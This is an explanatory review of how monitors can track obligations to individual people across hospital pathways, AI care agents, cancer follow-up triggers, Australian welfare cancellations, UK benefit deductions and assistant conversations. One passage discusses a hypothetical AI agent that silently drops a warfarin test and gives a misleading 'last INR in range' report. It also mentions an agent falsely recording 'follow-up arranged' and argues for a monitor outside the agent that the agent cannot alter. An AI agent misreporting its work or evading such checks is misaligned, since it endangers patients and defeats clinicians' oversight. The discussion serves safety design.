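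Other departures from a pathway are good medicine, especially for patients with several illnesses. Chen, Lehmann and Malin (2024), in *Digital Information Ecosystems in Modern Care Coordination and Patient Care Pathways*, retell the case of a man with several chronic conditions who had a hip replacement. In the next 21 months he had two major operations and nine transfers between care settings. No single pathway describes a history like his. Chen and colleagues warn that information systems don't record all care.

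Pathways can also contradict one another. Suppose a man has heart failure and arthritis. His heart pathway calls for an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, and his arthritis pathway calls for an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen. If his doctors follow both pathways, he takes all three drugs, which together can injure his kidneys. A doctor who leaves out the ibuprofen protects him, but software that checks only the arthritis pathway reports a missing step. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) addresses this kind of conflict.

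A rule can include exceptions for known conflicts. The arthritis rule could exempt anyone who takes an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, and a separate, higher-priority rule could forbid the combination. For exceptions nobody foresaw, the monitor can accept a clinician's recorded reason, as the nodule patient's rule does with cancellations. Someone should check a sample of these reasons against the patients' notes.

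The remaining cases need expert judgement, and Monteiro and colleagues recommend that experts review the patients with the highest alignment costs. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), which evaluates an AI system for planning treatment, provides a useful scale for such reviews. Specialists use it to record whether a plan conflicts with a guideline and, if so, whether the conflict is justified. A checker that outputs only "conforms" or "deviates" would not distinguish the doctor who withheld ibuprofen from one who forgot it.

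A justified departure from the pathway can also leave a need unmet. The man with heart failure still has a painful knee, so cancelling his ibuprofen should create an obligation to find another treatment. A list of pathway steps has no obvious place for that obligation.

### How an agent can lose a blood test

Obligations are also easy to lose when an AI agent manages care over weeks. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much can cause bleeding and too little can allow a clot, so the patient needs regular blood tests of the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The results have been stable, but a test falls due while the patient is travelling. A clinician has approved a protocol that lets an agent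 handle the problem.

| What the agent does | Why it is defensible | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Postpones the test briefly | The protocol allows it | Nobody is responsible for the new test |
| Continues the authorised dose | The clinician has not changed it | The dose may no longer suit the patient |
| Reports that the last INR was in range | This is true | Someone takes it as evidence about today |
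| Closes the task of contacting the patient | The agent has finished that task | The only reminder disappears |

Liu and Liu add a condition to the first step. A good last result does not by itself make it safe to postpone the test, because a new medicine or an illness can change warfarin's effect. An agent-level evaluation could catch an agent that ignores this. But if the patient qualifies for a delay, all four steps can pass and the test may still never take place.

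The paper distinguishes reversibility, a property of an action, from recoverability, a property of the patient's trajectory. Closing the task is easy to reverse because anyone can reopen it. But if the task held the only reminder, nobody has a reason to reopen it, and the chance to correct the problem shrinks each day. An irreversible action may still leave the patient recoverable if monitoring continues and other treatments are available.

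Finishing tasks is a poor measure of safety. Liu and Liu cite PatientAgentBench, a test of health care agents. The agents completed 93 to 100 per cent of tasks but scored 32 to 88 per cent on the quality of triage, which is deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

### The obligation ledger

Liu and Liu's main remedy is an obligation ledger, a list of what somebody still has to do for the patient. Each entry records the action, its deadline and an accountable owner. For the postponed blood test, the ledger also holds a test location and another way to reach the patient. With invented details, the entry might be:

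| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Test the INR and review the result |
| Deadline | 14 June |
| Owner | Nurse at the anticoagulation clinic |
| Location | Laboratory near the patient's hotel |
| Other contact | The patient's daughter |
| Status | Open |

When the agent closes its outreach task, this entry stays open. It can close in only two ways:

- **Verified completion.** The ledger needs a result that matches both the patient and this obligation, and a documented review of that result. Somebody must also have completed any follow-up or accepted responsibility for it.
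- **Authorised cancellation.** Someone with the authority to cancel the test records a clinical reason.

An obligation stays open when it is passed to another service, and the transfer counts only once the new owner accepts. The entry also has to persist when software is updated or one agent replaces another. The nodule patient's insurer could have closed its request on day 36 without affecting an entry like this.

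A second register lists the remaining ways to detect or correct a problem, such as a booked review, an open referral or a working phone number. An agent that cancels a referral may remove the patient's best chance of getting help without changing the ledger, which covers only what must still happen.

### A monitor outside the agent

An agent that has lost track of the test can't be relied on to report that it has done so. Liu and Liu therefore place the monitor in a separate service, with its own accountable owner in the health system. The monitor compares the ledger with patient records, laboratory data and confirmations that messages arrived. It uses fixed rules to check for missed deadlines, missing owners and failed contacts, and clinicians review anything ambiguous. The agent cannot change the monitor's thresholds, the criteria for completion or the evidence.

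The monitor also has to work when nothing happens, so it checks deadlines by the calendar. If it ran only when the agent acted, it would stop running once the agent closed the task and took no further action.

An alarm on 14 June would be too late to get the test done on time. In the framework, the monitor acts earlier, when the time left falls within a response buffer and nobody has confirmed the arrangements for the test. Clinicians have to set the buffer. One simple way would be to add up the time needed to reach the patient (c), obtain a result (t) and review it (r), then subtract the total from the deadline D:

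alarm date = D − (c + t + r)

With three days for contact, one for the test and two for the review, the alarm date is 8 June. From then on, the agent may not postpone the test again or change the dose unless a clinician explicitly restores its authority. If a result takes seven days instead of one, the alarm date moves to 2 June. The same delay therefore uses up a larger share of the safety margin for a patient who lives far from a laboratory, which is why Liu and Liu also treat recoverability as a matter of equity.

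A monitor and an agent can still fail together even if they are separate systems. If both read results from the same laboratory feed and the feed stops, neither has current information. Liu and Liu call for regular signals that show each system is running, checks that expected events have arrived, and backup routes for alarms. They also want evidence that a responsible person received the alarm and accepted the case, since a message can arrive without anyone acting on it.

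### The recovery margin

Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity to correct a patient's care the recovery margin. It has at least three parts:

- **Biological reserve** is whether the patient's body and the time available for treatment still permit correction. For warfarin, the signs include the latest INR, its trend, and symptoms of bleeding or clotting.
- **Operational reserve** is whether the service can test, contact and treat the patient in time. It depends on the days left, the patient's reachability and the availability of a reviewer.
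- **Epistemic reserve** is whether the information is reliable enough to recognise a problem and choose a response. It falls as the last INR ages, or if the medicine list is incomplete or the result might belong to someone else.

In the warfarin example, each failed attempt to reach the patient reduces the operational reserve, and each day without a new INR result reduces the epistemic reserve. Nobody knows whether the biological reserve is intact. Liu and Liu insist that a missing INR counts as uncertainty, not as evidence that the patient is well.

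They also warn against combining the parts into one score, because a good result from last month can't make up for being unable to reach the patient today. Keeping the parts separate avoids the problem with Franchini and colleagues' margins, which rank a failed measurement above a high blood pressure. But clinicians then have to choose and defend a threshold for each part.

The framework is conceptual and nobody has tested it on patients. Liu and Liu describe the indicators and thresholds as proposals, and the warfarin case is hypothetical. They warn of possible drawbacks, including too many alarms and clinicians who approve requests out of habit. In fragmented care there may be no clinician to take over. They think the framework may add little to short tasks that end with a clinician's review.

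The warfarin example also has a simpler remedy. A hospital could forbid the agent to close a task while the related test is outstanding, and evaluate whether it follows that rule. This would be enough if one system held both the task and the test. The ledger becomes more useful when the test belongs to another organisation, or when one agent replaces another halfway through.

### Searching records for missed follow-up

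A ledger can track only the obligations that someone has entered. Electronic triggers don't depend on those entries. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes them as programs that search patients' records for warning signs, such as an abnormal result with no recorded follow-up. They predate AI agents, and researchers have tested them in randomised trials.

Daniel Murphy, Hardeep Singh and colleagues published one of the most informative trials in 2015. A companion paper, *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* (Meyer, Murphy and Singh, 2016), gives its design and main results. The trial took place at a Veterans Affairs facility and a private health system in the United States, and randomly assigned 72 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners to an intervention group or to usual care. The triggers searched the records of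 about 118,400 of their patients over 15 months.

Each trigger found results that could indicate lung, bowel or prostate cancer, then excluded patients who needed no further evaluation, and finally excluded those who had already had follow-up. The deadlines were 30 days for lung, 60 for bowel and 90 for prostate, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Research*.

The triggers flagged 1,256 patients, and chart reviewers confirmed that 749 of them needed follow-up, so about 60 per cent of the flags were correct. The trial's registration, listed in Veeva's *Effectiveness of electronic health record based interventions*, had set a target precision of at least 50 per cent to avoid tiring clinicians with false alarms.

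After excluding 16 patients whose clinicians had left, the trial compared 369 patients in the intervention group with 364 in usual care. For the intervention group, researchers sent the clinician a secure email about each confirmed delay. If they found no follow-up after a week, they called up to three times, and if they reached nobody, they told the clinic's director.

By the final review, seven months after the abnormal result, 73.4 per cent of the intervention group had received a diagnostic evaluation, compared with 52.2 per cent of the control group. The median time to evaluation for possible bowel cancer fell from 200 days to 104. Evaluation for possible prostate cancer also came sooner. The result for possible lung cancer was inconclusive, with only 19 patients.

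This is good evidence that a check on the patient's record can find gaps that usual care leaves open. But more than half the patients receiving usual care were evaluated without the intervention, so it led to about 21 additional evaluations for every 100 confirmed delays. Allowing for false alarms, that is about one additional evaluation for every eight flagged records. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the intervention improved anyone's health. Doctors diagnosed 13 cancers in the intervention group and 10 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

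Detecting a delay did not ensure follow-up. Follow-up occurred after emails in 41 of 369 cases (11.1 per cent) and after phone calls in 225 of 328 (68.6 per cent). Calls to nurses worked as well as calls to doctors. Some of these patients would have had follow-up anyway, so the figures overstate the effect of the messages. Even so, a hospital that installed the triggers and only sent emails should expect much less than the trial's result. The trial also doesn't show how automatic alarms would perform, because reviewers removed the false ones before clinicians heard about them.

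The same triggers could find a task that an AI agent left undone, since their rules don't depend on who should have acted. But if the agent wrongly writes "follow-up arranged" in the notes and a trigger accepts that as evidence of follow-up, the trigger will miss the patient. Liu and Liu's requirement for evidence that the agent can't alter would prevent this.

### Later trials had smaller effects

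A later trial in 44 US primary care practices included patients who were overdue for follow-up of abnormal breast, cervical, bowel or lung screening results. Most patients had not completed follow-up after 120 days, even when practices combined electronic reminders with outreach and help in arranging care. Radiology Business reports that 31.4 per cent of patients who received this combination completed follow-up in that time, compared with 22.9 per cent under usual care.

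*Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer*, an Australian trial published in 2025, found no clear benefit from software that searched general practices' records for abnormal blood tests associated with cancer and recommended what to do next. *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that, among 7,555 patients at risk, 76.2 per cent received appropriate follow-up in practices with the software and 70 per cent in the comparison practices. The estimated effect was 2.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.8 to 7.9, which includes zero.

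One possible reason is that the Australian software left practices to act on its recommendations, whereas Murphy and colleagues' team telephoned about individual patients. Follow-up was also much higher to begin with in Australia, which left less room for improvement.

Follow-up of lung nodules has more room for improvement. *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis*, published in October 2026, cites estimates that 50 to 60 per cent of US patients with nodules found by chance don't receive the follow-up that guidelines recommend. The causes it lists include poor communication between providers, a lack of automated tracking and unclear responsibility, similar to those in the nodule patient's story.

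Tracking systems seem to help these patients. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines*, a review of earlier studies, reports that patients in tracking systems were between 1.29 and 3.46 times as likely to achieve the outcomes the studies measured. These comparisons were unadjusted, so differences between the groups could account for some of the benefit. Every study in the review reported success, which may mean that less successful ones were never published.

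### What language models add

The newest triggers use language models to reduce the time doctors spend on false alarms. Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, tested six models on emergency department records that two triggers had already flagged. One trigger flagged patients admitted to the hospital within 72 hours after the department sent them home, and the other flagged patients who moved from a general ward to intensive care within 24 hours.

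Both triggers were much less precise than Murphy and colleagues' search for missing follow-up. Precision was lower still in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, which searched for children who returned, got worse or died after an emergency visit.

| What the trigger looks for | Records flagged | Problems confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
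| Abnormal cancer-related result without follow-up | 1,256 | 749 | 60% |
| Admission within 72 hours of going home | 191 | 21 | 11.0% |
| Ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 97 | 18 | 18.6% |
| Children who returned, got worse or died | 2,937 | 76 | 2.6% |

The studies used different patients and definitions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The pattern may arise because the first trigger detects a specific unmet obligation, while the others detect that the patient is getting worse, which often happens even when the diagnosis was correct and timely.

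Doctors took a median of five minutes to review each record in Marks and colleagues' study, so reviewing all 288 would take 24 hours. Using the best model for each trigger to discard the least suspicious records would cut this to 12.2 hours, but could miss up to 20 per cent of the missed diagnoses that a full review would find. The researchers chose the models and cut-offs on the same records they used to measure the saving, so a hospital would probably save less time.

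GPT-5 mini agreed most with the doctors but found only 9 of the 21 missed diagnoses among returning patients and 1 of the 18 among patients moved to intensive care. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with them least but found 18 of the 21 and 10 of the 18. Most records contained no missed diagnosis, so a model that rarely reports one will usually agree with a doctor. Newer models have replaced both, but a hospital that chose a new model by its agreement with staff could still end up with a poor detector.

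False alarms can also increase after installation. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a Veterans Health Administration prediction model whose precision declined over time, and research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as repeats increased. A hospital therefore needs to keep measuring a trigger's precision after the first months.

Language models can also create the obligations that a monitor tracks. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) describes using GPT-4 Turbo to extract the recommended dates of patients' next colonoscopies from old reports and letters when a US health system changed its electronic records system. A date recorded only in a letter might otherwise never reach the new system.

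The quality of those obligations depends on the doctors who wrote the reports. *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* cites a large analysis in which radiologists differed almost sevenfold in how likely they were to recommend follow-up, even after adjustment for differences between patients and examinations. The nodule patient had a 90-day deadline because her radiologist asked for another scan. A different radiologist might not have asked for one, and the monitor would then have had no deadline to check.

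## Protecting claimants in benefit and case management systems

Benefit agencies, like hospitals, take people through set stages, and they track each person's progress with case management software. The software opens a case for each claimant, assigns tasks to staff and takes some actions by itself, such as stopping a payment.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a well-documented example. Since 2018 it has enforced the tasks that jobseekers must complete in return for benefits, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Contractors known as providers draw up most jobseekers' plans and report when jobseekers don't follow them. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides on financial penalties.

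| Part of the case | What it is for | Example from the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Case file | Holds what staff have recorded about the person | The job plan, past failures, obstacles such as illness |
| Stage | Determines which rules apply | Green, Warning or Penalty Zone |
| Task | Sets out what somebody must do next | Interview the jobseeker about whether the plan is realistic |
| Owner | Does the task or makes the decision | The provider after three failures, Services Australia after five |
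| Automatic action | Follows a recorded event without a further decision | Payment stops after a failure in the Penalty Zone |

A jobseeker who misses an appointment without a valid reason gets a demerit. After the third demerit, the provider interviews the jobseeker, and after the fifth, Services Australia assesses whether they can meet their plan's requirements. If it decides they can, the jobseeker enters the Penalty Zone, where they lose one week's payment for the next failure and two weeks' payment for the one after that. A third failure in the Penalty Zone, usually the eighth overall, can end the payment, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. The jobseeker must then reapply and goes four weeks without payment.

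### When the case closes and the need remains

When the agency cancels a payment, its work on that payment ends, but the jobseeker still has no job and now has no benefit. Services Australia's staff instructions list "Customer failed to re-engage" as a coded reason for some of these cancellations. Someone who had found work and someone in hospital would get the same code. If the payment restarts, the software generally returns the person to their previous zone.

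Case files often lack the facts that matter most. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, observed Services Australia's interviews with jobseekers and found the providers' records minimal and generic. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Services Australia assessed 3,820 jobseekers with providers between July and September 2024 and found that 51 per cent could not meet their plans. In about 60 per cent of those cases, the main reason was newly revealed information. Some jobseekers may have told their provider earlier without the provider recording it.

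Services Australia also investigated 18,170 failures that providers reported in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024, and overturned 27 per cent of them after talking to the jobseeker. Illness and confusion about the requirement each accounted for about a fifth of the reasons. These jobseekers' payments had already stopped because suspension in the Penalty Zone was immediate, whereas jobseekers in the other zones had five business days to explain themselves first.

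A decision in the jobseeker's favour can still leave them with a plan they can't meet. When an interview or assessment finds that someone can't meet their plan, they return to the Green Zone, and the plan should change too. DEWR reviewed a set of providers' interviews in early 2024 and found that 54 per cent had not followed the correct procedure for updating the requirements. A jobseeker whose plan isn't updated could collect new demerits for the same impossible tasks, while the file shows a completed interview and a return to good standing.

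A person-level property for this gap would require that, once anyone finds a jobseeker unable to meet a plan, nobody records another demerit until the plan changes. A monitor could check this by comparing the dates of the finding, the new plan and the next demerit, but it could not tell whether the new plan was more realistic than the old one.

### How 964 people lost their payments unlawfully

Until April 2022, the law required officials to penalise a jobseeker in the Penalty Zone who had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected a jobseeker's excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate in that person's circumstances. The government explained the amendment with the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

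The software stayed the same and cancelled a jobseeker's payment as soon as an official recorded that the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse for a third failure in the Penalty Zone. The officials did not consider the new question either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that these 985 cancellations, which affected 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, were unlawful.

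Several groups had a chance to notice the problem. DEWR's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must", then accepted DEWR's assurance that no processes would need to change.

Later quality checks relied on the same assumption. DEWR tested its software against business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone had tested it against the law. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that the law did not support, but its staff believed the law supported the cancellations. Outside lawyers pointed out the fault in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July.

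First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, but an average of only 16 per cent of people using the providers' service. Someone could have noticed this disparity from totals alone, as with children's share of the coverage losses in the Medicaid renewal error. It would have been a reason to examine the cancellations, although the disparity alone would not have been enough to identify which legal step was missing.

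### Would a legal check have been enough?

A suitable property is that no payment ends for repeated failures until an authorised official has recorded why cancellation is appropriate for that person. With p for the person and f for the failure that triggers the penalty:

∀p ∀f □( cancelled(p, f) → ◆ considered(p, f) )

Some people lost their payments more than once, so the rule needs f, just as the scan rule needed a separate monitor for each nodule.

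All 985 cancellations would have violated this property. If the software had checked the property before acting, it would have blocked the first cancellation. The extra decisions would not have taken much staff time, since 985 cancellations in 27 months is about 36 a month across the country.

To write the rule in 2022, someone would have had to notice that "must" had become "may", and anyone who noticed could have asked for the software to be changed. An ordinary legal check comparing each automatic action with the amended law would therefore have prevented the same cancellations. The outside lawyers found the fault without tracking any individual jobseeker.

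However, to be adequate, that legal check had to cover the whole decision, from the provider's report to the lost payment, and not only the software. An automatic cancellation might have been lawful if officials had weighed the jobseeker's circumstances before recording the failure, and the code alone would not show whether they had. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed DEWR's software in 2025 and concluded that it could give no assurance about the decisions the software produced. But DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) explains that the review did not cover Services Australia's systems or decisions made by people.

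A broader property, independent of the amendment's wording, could prohibit automatic cancellation of anyone's whole benefit, for any reason, until an official has considered their circumstances. A monitor checking this property would also have raised alarms before 2022, when the law required cancellation. DEWR could fairly have called those false alarms, even though some of the jobseekers affected might have been left without money for rent. The agency would have had to decide whether to use the monitor to enforce the law or to find people at risk.

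The broader property covers every route to the same loss. DEWR's pause in July 2024 applied to one section of the law, and another 45 people then had their payments cancelled automatically under a different section. The Commonwealth Ombudsman said these cancellations should not have happened.

### A missed deadline that a monitor could have caught

That other section concerns jobseekers whose payments are already suspended. They have four weeks after being notified to do what is required, such as contacting their provider, or to give a valid reason for the original failure. If they do neither, their payments may end. In September 2024, DEWR discovered that its software had not been applying this rule correctly. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces the fault to a change in December 2020. The repairs corrected the dates used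 to calculate the four weeks and ensured that notices went out as intended.

Many more people may have lost money this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a *Guardian* analysis that puts the number of people with illegally cancelled payments above 300,000.

This fault is a stronger argument for a monitor than the missing discretion is. The monitor would check that no payment ends less than four weeks after the jobseeker is notified. The check requires two dates from each person's trace and no knowledge of recent amendments. A monitor running in December 2020 could have reported the first early cancellation immediately. It would need to take the notification date from a delivery record, because using the date on which the software was supposed to send the notice could repeat the software's error.

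An ordinary software test could also have found this fault, by suspending an invented jobseeker and checking when the payment ended. The monitor, however, keeps checking real cases after the test is over. The fault went undiscovered for nearly four years, so continued checking would have been valuable even though a single organisation's software caused the fault.

### The restart

On 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted cancellations for missing the four-week deadline and suspensions for refusing suitable work. It first removed all recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions, so nobody began with penalties from the faulty period. DEWR reports that jobseekers now have five business days to respond before a suspension, and that a new team at the department checks the framework continuously.

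Penalties for repeated failures are still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan, expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with people involved in key decisions. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* says officials will consider circumstances such as the risk of homelessness and experience of domestic violence before reducing or cancelling a payment.

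The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of legal safeguards for automated employment services. More than three years later the secretary had not issued it, and the Ombudsman recommended that the secretary comply. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and is considering the responses. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to restart cancellations, arguing that legal questions remained and the safeguards were inadequate.

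Human involvement will satisfy the property about considered decisions, but it may not protect people much if case files still contain as little information as the Ombudsman found. An official can consider everything on file and still not know that the jobseeker is homeless. One of the new safeguards requires providers, before suspending a payment, to declare that they are satisfied the person refused work. As with clinicians' recorded reasons, a monitor can confirm that the declaration exists but not that it was justified.

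### Britain's cap on debt deductions

Several decisions that are each correct can also cause harm together. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can deduct money from it to repay debts to DWP itself, the tax authority, a landlord or a water company.

DWP caps the total of these deductions, whoever the creditors are. Since April 2025, the limit in most cases has been 15 per cent of the standard allowance (the basic monthly amount before additions for rent or children), down from 25 per cent. Like the daily limit on paracetamol, the cap applies to the total over a fixed period, in this case a month.

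A single person aged 25 or over has a standard allowance of £424.90 a month in 2026–27, so the cap is £63.74. Suppose a woman on this allowance owes money to three creditors:

- DWP gave her an advance when she first claimed, and she agreed to repay £30 a month.
- Her water company is owed arrears, for which the rate is a flat 5 per cent of the allowance, or £21.25.
- The tax authority overpaid her tax credits in the past, and recovery can take up to 15 per cent, or £63.74.

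Each request is permitted on its own, but together they come to £114.99, or 27 per cent of her allowance. *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026* (2026) outlines the priority order DWP applies. Advances come first, then debts to third parties such as landlords and utilities, then debts to government.

| Creditor | Taken with a £30 advance repayment | Taken with a £45 advance repayment |
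|---|---|---|
| DWP, for the advance | £30.00 | £45.00 |
| Water company | £21.25 | Nothing |
| Tax authority | £12.49 | £18.74 |
| Total | £63.74 | £63.74 |

With a £30 repayment, the tax authority gets whatever is left under the cap after the other two deductions. With a £45 repayment, only £18.74 is left, which is less than the water company's £21.25. DWP's staff guidance, *Deductions*, says that a flat-rate deduction must be taken in full or not at all, so the water company gets nothing. The tax authority can accept a smaller sum, so it receives money even though it is lower in the priority order. The woman loses the same amount in both cases, and the unpaid debts are deferred until there is room under the cap.

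DWP lets some deductions exceed the cap when keeping to it could cause a worse harm. It calls these last resort deductions, and they cover child maintenance, housing arrears, and gas and electricity arrears. If the woman owed rent instead of water charges, and DWP was recovering the £45 advance, her landlord would still get the minimum rate of 10 per cent, or £42.49. Her deductions would total £87.49, almost 21 per cent of her allowance. This would leave her with less each month, but it might stop her from being evicted.

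A program that checks the cap also has to account for rounding. DWP rounds deductions to the nearest penny and rounds half-pennies up. On this allowance, three flat-rate deductions add up to £63.75, a penny above the rounded cap. A program that ignored rounding could send staff a false alarm for every claimant on this allowance with three such debts.

### What the May 2026 figures show

In May 2026, about 3.3 million households, or 47 per cent of those on Universal Credit, had at least one deduction. The average was £53 a month, according to DWP. About 21 per cent of all Universal Credit households were at the 15 per cent limit, and a further 2 per cent were above it because of last resort deductions.

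Those percentages include households with no debts to repay. About 45 per cent of households with deductions, or roughly 1.5 million, were at the limit. Some of them might not lose more without the limit, because a single overpayment can take the full 15 per cent. The figures show that the limit affects a large group, but they don't measure how many people it saves from hardship.

Deductions often come from more than one kind of debt. In the same month, 32 per cent of households were repaying advances, 23 per cent government debts and 11 per cent third parties. These shares add up to 66 per cent, but only 47 per cent of households had any deduction, so households with deductions had an average of about 1.4 of the three kinds. A check that covers only one creditor would miss any deductions for the others.

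The cap is a person-level property in what it protects, but DWP can enforce and test it alone. Every deduction comes out of a payment that DWP makes, so DWP can work out the total before paying, without asking creditors to share their records with one another. An ordinary test of DWP's program could check the cap thoroughly if the tester gives the program several debts at once and examines what the claimant receives.

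### What the cap leaves out

Under the same arrangement, the cap covers only what DWP counts as a deduction. DWP treats fraud penalties and benefit sanctions, which cut payments when claimants break conditions, as reductions in the award. It leaves them out of its statistics, and debt deductions can continue alongside them while there is enough benefit left. Suppose a sanction removes £200 in a month when the woman also has £63.74 in deductions. She loses 62 per cent of her standard allowance, but her deductions are still within the 15 per cent cap.

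Payments for current fuel and water use fall outside the cap too. DWP can deduct these while also recovering arrears for the same utility. It needs the claimant's consent only when the two together exceed 25 per cent of the standard allowance plus any payments for children. For a single person without children, that threshold is about £106 a month, well above the £63.74 cap. Unlike repayments of an old debt, these deductions pay for something the claimant is using now, but they still reduce the money available for food.

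The cap is also calculated from the standard allowance, not from the payment she receives. Universal Credit falls as earnings rise, and DWP takes deductions from what is left. If the woman's wages reduced her payment to £70, DWP could deduct £63.74 and leave her £6.26. For some debts, the guidance allows deductions that leave only a penny of benefit. She would still have her wages, so a property about whether she could afford essentials would have to count them, along with repayments on any bank loans or credit cards, which DWP doesn't handle.

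Claimants in difficulty can ask for lower deductions, but only for benefit debts, Social Fund loans (an older form of government loan) and rent arrears. Flat-rate deductions, such as those for water arrears, cannot be reduced this way, so a claimant whose hardship comes mainly from those debts could ask for help that nobody has the power to give.

Finally, the cap applies to a household's award. In Universal Credit, a household is a single claimant or a couple who claim together, plus any children, rather than everyone at an address. A couple aged 25 or over has a standard allowance of about £667 a month, so their cap is about £100. Deductions for one partner's old debts can reduce the money both partners live on. The flat rate for water arrears also rises from £21.25 to about £33 when the woman moves in with a partner and they claim jointly, even though her debt is the same. If they later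 separate and both owe money, each has a cap of £63.74, so their deductions can total about £127 a month while they pay for two homes.

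## Following a user's condition across conversations with an assistant

A single AI assistant can also fail someone over several conversations, even if each reply looks safe. The conversations are all with one system, so nobody has to combine records from different organisations. In a hypothetical example, a man uses the same assistant three times in March and starts a new conversation each time.

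| Date | What he writes | What the assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | He has gambled away his savings and closed his betting accounts | Sympathy and a helpline number |
| 9 March | Which lenders pay out the same day? | A fair comparison, with a warning about interest |
| 20 March | How does an accumulator work? | A correct explanation of this bet on several results at once |

An evaluator who judges each reply separately would pass all three. Judging whole conversations can catch harm that builds up during one long exchange, but here each conversation is harmless on its own. Only someone who reads all three conversations in order can tell that a man with a gambling problem may have borrowed money to bet.

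A suitable rule is that once a user discloses a gambling problem, no reply helps them bet for the next w days:

□(disclosed → □≤w ¬betting help)

This rule uses the man's history, but it is still a standard for the assistant's replies. Whether he places the bet and loses his rent is a fact about his own condition, which the conversations may never mention. Most research on assistants uses facts about the user to evaluate replies, and much less of it tracks the user's condition.

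### The same reply, judged with and without the profile

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety verdict depends on facts about the user. They based their questions on Reddit posts about health and personal finance, with six questions for each of eight themes, such as managing debt. They put these questions, which contained no personal details, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded.

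Professionals with experience in health care or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described each with 14 facts, such as income and debt. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that compounded one another, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It considered how likely and how severe any harm would be, and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards. It scored each reply for a generic user and again for a user with a particular profile. The average scores were roughly:

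| User's vulnerability | Without the profile | With the profile, health | With the profile, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The replies were identical, so the drop came entirely from what the judge knew about the user. The three models had received only the question, so the drop doesn't show that they ignored information about the user.

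The second study gave the models some of the missing context by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. In one version, professionals ordered the facts by relevance to safe advice. In the other, regular users of language models ordered them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The added facts raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without the profile.

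The two rankings produced no significant difference, probably because they were so similar. Their top five facts overlapped by an average of 4.5 for health and 3.75 for finance. People therefore seem willing to mention the facts professionals consider important, but five facts were not enough to close the gap. Real users may also disclose less than they say they would.

The main weakness is that no experts checked the scores given by the judge, o3. It may have marked replies down whenever a profile listed debts and illnesses, regardless of the advice. Kempermann and colleagues treat the consistent pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge was reliable. But o3 did all the scoring, so any bias it had would appear in every comparison.

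A judge could also err the other way. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested both general models and models trained to classify safety, and argues that such judges have rigid priors and don't adapt to context. The direction of Kempermann and colleagues' result is still plausible, since advice to skip meals, for example, is riskier for someone who takes insulin, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

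### When the model has the profile

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark that covers replies that are safe for most people but put a particular group at risk. For example, an order for beer is routine unless the customer is pregnant. The benchmark largely avoids the missing-context objection because the model receives the user's profile.

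It has 157 profiles, which describe medical conditions or criminal records, and 1,507 instructions that would be harmful to carry out for a user with the matching profile. A model's safety score, S, is the percentage of these it refuses. Another 429 instructions come with a harmless profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record, and the helpfulness score, H, is the percentage of these it carries out. The overall score is

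2SH / (S + H),

which is low if either part is low.

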